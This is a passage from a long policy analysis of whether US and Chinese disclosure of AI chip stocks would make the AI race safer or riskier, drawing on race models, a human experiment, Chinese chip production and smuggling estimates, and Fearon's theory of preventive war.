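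The average is the right figure for governments that must agree on disclosure before they know how far apart they are. The United States and China already know roughly how their chip stocks compare. If those stocks measured capability, the wide-gap column would apply.

The journal version of the article misprints the condition under which public information is riskier in the winner-take-all limit. It gives the condition as μ > ((η + 1)³ + η²) / 3η, but the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a square in place of the cube. With the cube, the threshold at η = 0.9 would be 2.8, so public information would be safer at μ = 2, which contradicts the averages above.

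Armstrong and colleagues concluded more broadly from their model that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another and about themselves. They noted an exception when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. At η = 0.5 and μ = 1, for instance, the average risk is 0.42 with public information and 0.56 with private information.

The race in their model is safest when neither side knows even its own capability. Each then has an even chance of winning. At η = 0.9 and μ = 2, a state that starts from complete safety and gives up a small amount ε of it raises its chance of winning by ε/2. Winning is worth 0.9 more than losing, so the expected gain is 0.45ε. But the state also adds a risk ε of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.5ε. Because the loss exceeds the gain, neither side cuts corners, and the risk of disaster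 is zero.

### How much luck is in the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that the harm from publicity depends on decisiveness (*m*), which is how reliably a performance lead wins the race. In their main example, with η = 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is riskier on average than private information only when *m* is above 6. At *m* = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), gives an average risk of 0.31 with public information and 0.36 with private at *m* = 4, and 0.47 with public and 0.45 with private at *m* = 7.

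This is because states that know they are evenly matched respond strongly to decisiveness, *m*. In the model's equilibrium, each chooses a safety of 2 / (η*m*). If *m* falls from 10 to 5, their safety doubles from 0.22 to 0.44, and if *m* is below about 2.2, both are completely safe. States with private information never learn that they are evenly matched, so their safety rises more slowly as *m* falls, and weak states keep taking risks in the hope that their rival is weak too.

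The same conditions give the risk with public information for the two pairs in the earlier example:

| Decisiveness *m* | Chance that a performance lead of 0.1 wins | Risk with a gap of 0.7 | Risk with a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0.06 | 0 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.22 | 0.89 |

The wide gap is much safer than the narrow one unless decisiveness is very low. But the winner-take-all limit overstates the wide gap's safety in a race with some luck. At *m* = 10, the laggard wins 14 per cent of the time, and its safety is only 0.19 when it does.

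In the example with the wide gap, publicity cuts the laggard's safety from 0.26 to 0.08. This does no harm in the winner-take-all case, where the laggard never wins and the loser never uses its technology. However, a Chinese developer that came second would still release its models. When Emery-Xu and colleagues also counted the loser's safety, the race became more dangerous with either kind of information, partly because each state then bore less of the harm from its own carelessness.

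It's hard to say how decisive the AI race is. The 2022 draft suggests that it would be more decisive if progress came from adding computing power to known methods, and less so if researchers still had to search among many ideas. Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains suggests a less decisive race, which would make publicity about chips less dangerous when the race is close. It also means that chip totals are a poorer guide to capability, so publicizing them would reveal less.

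Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. They classify the missile race of the 1950s as a high-risk race with a wide gap and private information, and suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented it. They use the space race after Sputnik as an example of a close race that publicity made more dangerous, and contrast it with South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which did not set off a race. In their fourth case, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil knew they were far behind and chose not to compete.

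These cases offer only loose support. Countries in the treaty also received civilian technology and feared retaliation if they built weapons, so the known gap is just one possible reason for their restraint. South Africa built six bombs, which still left it far behind the superpowers. In the missile race, the United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that it was ahead.

### Laggards that gamble and laggards that give up

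A wide gap can also be more dangerous than a narrow one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and some chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can use the technology before mastering it, at the risk of a disaster for both sides, or it can wait. A state at the top level wins without that risk. Both states always know each other's level, so the model shows how they behave when the gap is known, but not how discovering the gap changes their behaviour.

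Each state's chance of winning by waiting explains much of the result. Suppose that each state has a one-in-four chance of advancing a step in each period, as in the paper's charts, and that neither acts until it has mastered the technology. If both are one step from mastery, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one is a step further back, its chance falls to about 21 per cent. That state then has less to lose by gambling on a version it doesn't fully understand, and the leader may act early to stay ahead.

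Whether the laggard gambles depends on enmity and on how good its technology is. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little hope of winning even by cutting corners, it holds back, and a gap is safer than a tie. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, a gap is riskier than a tie. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard that gambles to a runner who is behind but close enough to win by cheating. Runners who are far behind give up, while those who are level have a reasonable chance without cheating.

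The result of Stafford and colleagues differs from that of Emery-Xu and colleagues mainly because of timing. In the Emery-Xu model, both states choose once, and a leader with a wide gap can be safe and still fast enough to win. In the Stafford model, the leader needs time to learn how to use the technology safely, and the laggard can act before the leader has finished learning. China's best models are only months behind American ones, so China resembles a capable laggard more than one with no hope of winning.

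In the 1980s, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, and later Christopher Harris and John Vickers, studied patent races in which firms could see one another's progress. They found that a firm that fell behind could become discouraged and stop investing. If a patent is worth $100 million and another year of research costs $20 million, a firm with a 50 per cent chance of winning expects to gain $30 million by continuing. A firm with a 10 per cent chance expects to lose $10 million, so it quits, and the leader no longer has to hurry. If the trailing firm wrongly believed the race was even, it would continue, so revealing the gap would save both firms money.

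A known gap discourages the competitor who is behind only if the prize can go to just one winner, as with a patent. AI is also useful to the country that comes second. China would still want models for its factories and armed forces even if it knew that American ones would always be better. If the gap were known, Beijing might give up on being first and still buy as many chips.

For a known gap to calm a race, the laggard must also believe that it can't catch up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines a laboratory that can warn the public about a dangerous capability, knowing that the warning also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory has made progress. The warning may make the competitor speed up if it could still catch up, but discourages it if the lead is insurmountable. It's unclear whether China meets this condition, because a chip ratio of seven to one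 looks hard to overcome but a three-month lag between models does not.

Ding also found that the laboratories with the most advanced research more often withhold warnings that would spur the competitor, because they have the most to lose. Governments that could choose what to declare would have a similar reason to leave out anything that might provoke a rival.

### When a leader can afford to pause

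Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when a leader would slow down voluntarily. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than AI development at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

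If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, constant racing by both cannot be an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When one firm is ahead, restraint means that the leader stops, or slows to the speed of safety research, while the follower moves at full speed until it catches up. Then both keep to the safe speed.

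One of the paper's examples shows how much the leader's decision depends on the follower. The leader starts level with safety research, and the follower starts slightly behind. The payoffs below are in units of the leader's initial rate of profit, and the first payoff follows from the paper's formulas.

| What the leader does | What the follower does after catching up | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
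| Slows to the safe speed | Slows too | 0.370 |
| Races throughout | Never catches up | 0.345 |
| Slows, then races again | Keeps racing | 0.340 |

If the leader slows down, the follower races until it catches up, whether or not it plans to slow down afterwards. The leader does best if the follower then joins the slowdown and worst if it keeps going. A compute declaration could help the leader estimate how long the follower would need to catch up, but it would not reveal what the follower intended to do after that.

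Fudenberg and Koh also examined what happens when firms can hide new models for a while before releasing them. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, firms keep to the understanding only if the delay is short enough. With the example's profit figures and a constant risk of similar size, the longest delay that still allows restraint is about three times the time the follower in the example needs to catch up.

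This supports openness about models more than openness about chips. A country's chip total would not reveal an unreleased model, but checks on how developers use their chips might, if they revealed a large training run early enough for the other side to respond.

### An experiment with a visible rival

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each representing a company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two split the prize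 if they tied.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, unlike the disasters in the models, which were shared.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent did not choose unsafe development significantly less often than those who faced 60 per cent. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

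The prize may explain why the level of risk made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safely would tie and get 59 points each. A player who made one unsafe choice against a rival who always chose safely would have 110.4 points and a setback risk of at most 10 per cent, even in the riskiest group. Allowing for that risk, the player would get about 99 points on average, so a single unsafe choice was very attractive in every group.

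After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants imitated their rivals. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe development nearly doubled if the rival had just done so. This suggests that showing a rival how carefully a country develops AI may matter more than showing how many chips the country has, although evidence of carelessness would presumably make the rival less careful too.

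The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe development by about a quarter, so participants who were behind took more risks. The effect was barely significant in a model that accounted for the participant's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant in one that didn't (p = 0.113). It also seems to have reversed when the participant had just chosen unsafely and the rival safely. This analysis was unplanned, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis for another experiment.

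The experiment also did not test the effect of disclosure, because every participant could always see both players' positions. The gaps were small, too. A player who chose unsafe development in every round could get at most 1.5 times as far as one who never did, well short of a gap of seven to one.

### Applying the models to the United States and China

The biggest obstacle to applying the models is that compute doesn't measure capability as they define it. In the winner-take-all model, capability also includes methods, staff and data, and its unit is the speed a state gives up by going from no safety to complete safety. A compute ratio of seven to one therefore can't be compared directly with the dividing line of 1.9 in that model's example.

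The comparison is more natural in units of time. Suppose complete safety would delay a developer by six months. A 13-month lead, the lag implied by the chip ratio, would then be a gap of about 2.2 (13/6), and the leader could be completely safe. A three-month lead, the lag between released models, would be a gap of 0.5, and the risk at η = 0.9 would be 0.44. If complete safety took two years, the risk would be 0.40 with the 13-month lead and 0.86 with the three-month lead. Washington could not work out from a verified chip total how long safety would take.

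Armstrong and colleagues thought the real situation in AI research was close to the case in which nobody knows even their own capability, because organisations know their resources but not how hard the problem is. A government that declared its chips would reveal a resource, but both sides could still be unsure how much capability those chips provided.

The models also compare near-total ignorance about a rival with complete knowledge. With so much already public, Washington and Beijing are somewhere in between. Even if knowing that the gap is wide calms the leader, some of that effect should already have happened.

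Treating the United States as a single competitor is also a problem. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with more than two teams, when information is public, the leader's level of safety depends on its lead over the second-placed team. Suppose OpenAI's capability is 1.2, Anthropic's is 1.1 and the best Chinese developer's is 0.5. If the enmity among them is 0.9, OpenAI's lead of 0.1 over Anthropic gives a risk of 0.89, and lowering the Chinese developer's capability to 0.3 doesn't change that risk. Two American companies might fear each other's success less than China's, but the government would need rules for its own companies before they could use a lead over China to be more careful.

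In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state cannot increase its capability during the race. They argue that such races are usually too short for governments to expand their budgets much. But China's total computing power more than doubled in a year, so Beijing could respond to a declaration by changing the gap.

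## Whether disclosure would speed up China's building and smuggling

Beijing could respond to a declaration by building, buying or smuggling more chips. How likely that is depends on why it is adding chips now. A trailing state may add chips because it knows it is behind, because it wants a secure supply when a rival is denying it chips, or because its companies can make money with more computing power.

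China would learn little from a declaration about being behind, since its own data administration already ranks it second. A declaration also wouldn't change how many customers Alibaba finds for its models. It could further restrict China's access to chips, but only if officials in Washington responded to the figures by tightening export controls. Whether disclosure would speed up China's building therefore depends largely on how the United States reacts.

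Being denied technology has so far been a powerful motive for China to build its own. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that two waves of American controls had "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and kept the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. The Biden administration then restricted China's access to AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese makers had nearly 41 per cent.

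Knowing it was behind had also spurred China to act. In 2014, years before these controls, Beijing set out to become a leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. But Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's chips as long as they could, so domestic makers had few customers until the controls gave them a market.

Recent plans are less help in separating the motives. DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University collection of expert comments, notes that China's 2026–30 national plan is the first since both the AI boom and the export controls began. Comparing it with the previous plan therefore can't show which of the two caused a change.

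### What China has built with the gap in view

China's official computing capacity for AI grew by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, according to *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*. Global capacity has been growing almost as fast, so China's growth does not by itself suggest a crash programme.

The industry ministry's five-year plan is more modest. *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), which covers the whole information and communications industry, sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025, which requires growth of 44 per cent a year. China added about 407 EFLOPS in the third quarter of 2026. If it added the same amount in each of the 17 remaining quarters, it would reach about 9,500 EFLOPS, within 3 per cent of the target.

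At the H100's 16-bit rating, the target equals 9.9 million H100e. The United States already had roughly 14 million at the end of 2025.

The plan also leaves investment almost flat, at 3.8 trillion yuan over five years compared with 3.7 trillion over the previous five. The Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) converts the new figure to $566 billion. That sum also has to pay for mobile networks and fibre. By comparison, Chan put the planned spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026 alone.

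These figures may understate Beijing's ambition. Officials often set targets they expect to beat, and operators could move money from phone masts to data centres without raising total spending. The plan calls for clusters of 100,000 chips or more, and for building infrastructure "moderately ahead" of need. A public plan for the telecoms industry would not reveal a secret military programme. Still, the gap was already public when the ministry wrote the plan, and the ministry did not set a target that would close the gap.

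### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips are in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved their import, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). They are equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, or nearly a quarter of China's official total. At its third-quarter pace, China would need more than four months to add that much capacity.

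Beijing has been letting H200s in slowly. In July, officials told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

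Washington's limit on the H200 is now looser than Beijing's. The US government has approved ten Chinese buyers. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten have the full allowance, they could buy a million H200s, five times the ceiling Beijing reportedly had in mind.

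This policy is hard to reconcile with the idea that a visible gap drives Beijing to acquire as much compute as it can. Chinese officials are accepting a slower build-up to protect domestic chipmakers and avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. They made a similar choice in 2025, when they restricted H20 imports after the Trump administration allowed sales to resume.

Chinese companies are much keener to buy because they have customers to serve. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. These companies would want the chips even if China were ahead.

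A declaration could strengthen either side of this argument within China. ByteDance could cite an official ratio of seven to one to argue for letting in more Nvidia chips, and Huawei could cite it to argue for more subsidies. Imports would narrow the gap within months but make China more dependent on the United States. Subsidies would take much longer to have an effect.

### How quickly factories could respond

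In a study of whether Huawei could catch up with Nvidia by 2030, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia would make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. In computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies built up a stockpile of more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Most of Huawei's production this year depends on that stockpile, on smuggling or on slower memory:

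| Source of memory | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply, which would cost more than $40 billion, its output would rise to only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

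Beijing could respond to disclosure by paying for more memory factories, but a huge expansion is already under way. Analysts expect CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to raise its production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Disclosure would speed up building only if it led Beijing to expand faster than this.

Chan thinks the main short-term bottleneck is making the processors themselves. Chinese factories must print fine circuits with older lithography machines, which takes more steps and ruins more chips. If Chan is right, extra memory would not help much until processor production caught up. Either way, money alone would produce few additional chips in the first year or two after a declaration.

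China's official total rose by about 1 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, more than Huawei can make in the whole year. Other suppliers account for part of the difference. The Chinese chipmaker Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and some of the rest presumably came from imports and smugglers.

A crash programme could matter more towards 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That single year's output would exceed the ministry's target for the entire national stock, but it would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

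Tighter American controls could have a similar delayed effect. They push Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, and Huawei's engineers learn what to fix from each failed training run. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. If developers don't have that option, Huawei's software may improve faster. Chan concluded that the controls slow China's AI development now but may speed up its chip industry later.

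### Wide use or a race to general intelligence

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices under a programme called "AI Plus", rather than build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. More than 30 per cent of China's larger manufacturers already use AI, according to CCTV News.

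If Beijing's main goal is to spread AI through China's economy, its need for chips depends on how many Chinese factories and consumers use AI. An announcement that the United States has the equivalent of 18 million H100 chips rather than 14 million would not change how many do. It would not discourage Beijing either, because in the race models a distant second gives up only when there is a single prize, and this goal does not have one.

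Chan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about achieving AGI. Beijing's rationing of H200s suggests that officials care about advanced models too. They are letting companies buy these chips, which are the scarcest, for training, but asking them to run finished models on Chinese processors. The 100,000-chip clusters in the ministry's plan would also be more useful for training very large models than for running a chatbot in a factory.

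The official programmes support Chan's reading for now, but Beijing could change course without buying different hardware, since many of the chips it installs for factories can also train models. American officials' comments on the figures might affect that decision more than the figures themselves. If Washington presented its total as proof that it was winning a race to superintelligence, Chinese leaders would have more reason to believe that one existed.

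### How many chips are smuggled

Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate combines two calculations, one of how many chips leave legal supply chains and one of how many chips Chinese dealers sell.

The analysts collected allegations of chips leaving legal supply chains from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for most of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Press reports suggest that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, cannot account for about 50,000 of the chips it imported.

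Epoch AI then adjusted for possibly false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the detection rate, as a simplified calculation shows. If half of the alleged chips, or 141,000 H100e, really reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 141,000 / 0.25 = 564,000, close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this calculation. At a detection rate of 10 per cent, the total is 1.4 million, and at 80 per cent it is 176,000. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its central estimate of that rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

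Epoch AI's dealer-based estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, most of them selling 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer, which gives a median of 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025.

The two results are close but not independent, because some of the same press reports probably describe the same chips at different points along their route. Epoch AI also borrowed much of the dealer method from CNAS (2025), an American think tank, which estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS cited a Chinese start-up founder who thought in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s.

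Trade statistics provide a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers would create this gap if they lied to Malaysian customs but told the truth to Chinese customs, where they had less to hide. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median.

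But trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. One country may record where a server was made and the other where it was shipped next. Also, not every server contains AI chips. The mismatch supports the view that smuggling is large but does not establish how much there is.

### The declarer's dilemma

If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, China had 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and a Chinese declaration that left out smuggled chips would report 1.34 million, a third less.

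Declaring the full stock would reveal the smuggling even if Beijing did not list the smuggled chips separately. American officials know roughly how many chips Nvidia has sold to China legally, and they could add an estimate of Chinese production. If the two came to 1.34 million, the rest of the declared stock would be smuggled chips. Beijing could claim that Huawei had made them, but it would have to overstate Huawei's output by three-quarters of what the company is likely to produce in 2026.

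Selling the chips is legal in China, so Beijing could disclose them without admitting to a crime under its own law. It might even enjoy showing that American controls had failed. But the companies that use the chips would risk more, since Washington could blacklist them and close their supply routes.

Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that the US government would try to block smuggling routes after they were disclosed. In September, C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Juniewicz published the trade mismatch the same month. In October, Malaysia seized servers worth $12.2 million whose shipper had declared them as electrical components (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026).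 On November 16, after further reports of Chinese purchases through Malaysia and Singapore, the US Commerce Department required licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*).

Other countries were also hurt. Even before the new rules, lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia, according to bankers cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Much of the Chinese compute in that region is legal, because Chinese companies are allowed to rent chips abroad. If an admission from Beijing led Washington to restrict rentals as well, Chinese developers would want even more chips at home.

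Leaving the smuggled chips out would avoid this admission but could do more harm than declaring nothing. American officials who believe Epoch AI's estimate would see a total of 1.34 million as a lie and would trust Beijing less on other subjects.

For now, Beijing avoids the choice by publishing a total with no breakdown. Its official figure for the end of 2025 converts to about 1.6 million H100e, between the totals with and without smuggled chips. Given the doubts about how the agencies count, outsiders can't tell whether the figure includes all, some or none of the smuggled chips. The choice would become pressing only if Beijing had to list its chips by type or let inspectors check them.

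### How serial numbers could expose an omission

Each accelerator has a serial number that its maker can usually trace to the first buyer. If Beijing declared serial numbers, Nvidia could compare them with its sales records. A chip in Shanghai that Nvidia had sold to a company in Malaysia would be evidence of diversion.

Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, has already traced a server this way. It said the machine, which was found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips, had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). The trace gives investigators a place to start, but it doesn't show who moved the server from Malaysia to Shanghai.

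If Beijing kept smuggled chips off the list but left them in declared data centres, inspectors would probably find them quickly. If smuggled chips made up a third of the chips at a site, an inspector who read ten serial numbers at random would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one unlisted chip (1 − (2/3)^10). Beijing's obvious response would be to move the smuggled chips to undeclared buildings.

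Investigators could then start with the foreign companies that bought the chips. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found only about 86,000. This kind of check doesn't require Beijing's help. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to enforce its existing controls, Washington needs similar information from a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

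However, the missing chips may not be in China. They could be in a warehouse or with another buyer in the same country, and WireScreen found Chinese resellers offering restricted Nvidia chips to Russia. Sales records could show that Beijing's total was probably too low, but not where the missing chips were.

### Would exposure deter smugglers?

A declaration with serial numbers would make smuggled chips less useful to large Chinese companies, which could no longer install them in declared data centres without exposing the smuggling. A university or small start-up that needed a few dozen chips could hide them more easily. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

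Smugglers would still have a strong incentive to supply buyers willing to take the risk. A server with eight H200s sells in China for about 6 million yuan, up from about 2 million a year earlier. If smugglers could still buy one abroad for 2 million, customs would have to seize more than two out of every three before they lost money. The threat of prison matters too, but at these prices a modest increase in the risk of seizure would not end the trade.

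Changes in legal supply seem to affect smuggling more than exposure does. In roughly the three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in China. When Washington allowed sales again in July, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall, though Epoch AI could not tell whether demand recovered after Beijing restricted H20 imports. If a declaration led Washington to tighten its controls, smugglers would face more risk but could also charge more.

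Disclosure could also make smuggling harder to observe. C4ADS found the university purchases in Chinese government records, and Juniewicz used China's customs data. If Beijing left smuggled chips out of its declaration, these records would contradict it, and officials would have a reason to stop publishing them. Chinese operators have already stopped submitting their best machines to the Top500 ranking. Smugglers could also move their routes to countries that the November rules don't cover. They already arrange deals by encrypted message, as Gerut reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026).

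A national total alone would probably have little effect on smuggling, because Beijing already publishes one. A detailed, verified list would deter large buyers, but Beijing is unlikely to provide it without some protection for the chips Chinese companies already have.

Beijing could weaken the smuggling trade without disclosing anything by letting in the H200 chips from Hong Kong. They would provide almost as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025, and Nvidia already has records of them.

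## Whether disclosure would invite preventive action

China could also narrow the gap by damaging American computing capacity or cutting off its supply, and the United States could use similar means to maintain it. A compute declaration could discourage such preventive action by correcting a mistaken belief about the rival, or encourage it by confirming an accurate one.

### Why rational governments fight

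War destroys things that both sides value. Two governments that agreed on how a war would end could divide whatever they were disputing in the same proportions and avoid the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon identified two main reasons why governments fight instead.

One obstacle to a peaceful settlement is private information. Suppose Washington and Beijing are dividing a prize worth 1, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Beijing thinks it would win with probability 0.4, so it will accept no less than 0.3 of the prize. Washington puts Beijing's chance at 0.15 and will concede at most 0.25, so no division satisfies both. If a verified exchange of figures persuaded both that Beijing's chance was 0.15, any Chinese share between 0.05 and 0.25 would leave both better off than fighting.

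Each side has a motive to exaggerate its strength, as Khrushchev did with his missiles, so an unverified figure would not settle the disagreement over who is stronger. A verified chip count would settle only part of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are often wrong. Two governments working from the same chip figures could therefore still both expect to win.

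Fearon's other reason is that a government may be unable to commit itself to a deal. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong enough to break it. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

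Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were alarmed by the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would not have been credible, because everyone could see that a stronger Russia would push harder there. Better information would not have helped, because both sides already agreed that Russia was growing stronger, and in Fearon's model that agreement is part of what causes the war.

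Robert Powell (2006) later argued that the same basic mechanism lies behind the different commitment problems Fearon described, including surprise attacks. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's reasons to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and finds commitment the greater danger. A compute declaration can help with the information problem, but its only effect on the commitment problem is to make the trend easier to see.

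### When a declining state attacks

Fearon's model lets us calculate how steep a decline must be to prompt a preventive war. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, forever. Each values the next period at δ times the present one, so at δ = 0.9 a permanent claim to the whole prize is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*₁ and a war later with probability *p*₂, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. Fearon treats the losses from war as a lump sum, but the algebra is simpler if the declining state loses *c* in every period from the war onward.

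Fighting now is therefore worth (*p*₁ − *c*) / (1 − δ) to the declining state. To keep the peace, the rising state can offer at most the whole prize for one period, which is worth 1. After that it is stronger, and it will concede only just enough to make war unattractive, which is *p*₂ − *c* in each period. Peace is then worth 1 + δ(*p*₂ − *c*) / (1 − δ). The declining state fights if war is worth more, which simplifies to

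*p*₁ − δ*p*₂ > (1 − δ)(1 + *c*).

With δ = 0.9 and *c* = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.12. If a state has odds of 0.4 and expects them to fall to 0.35, the left-hand side is 0.4 − 0.315 = 0.085, which is below 0.12, so the state keeps the peace. If it expects them to fall to 0.20, the left-hand side is 0.22, which is above 0.12, so it fights.

| Odds now | Odds expected later | Value of fighting now | Value of peace | Outcome |
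|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 2.8 | Peace |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 2.35 | Peace |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Peace |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 6.5 | 6.4 | War |

In this model, a constant gap never causes a war, however wide it is. If *p*₂ equals *p*₁, the left-hand side is *p*₁(1 − δ), which is always smaller than the right. A declaration showing that China was far behind but not falling further behind would give it no reason to attack.

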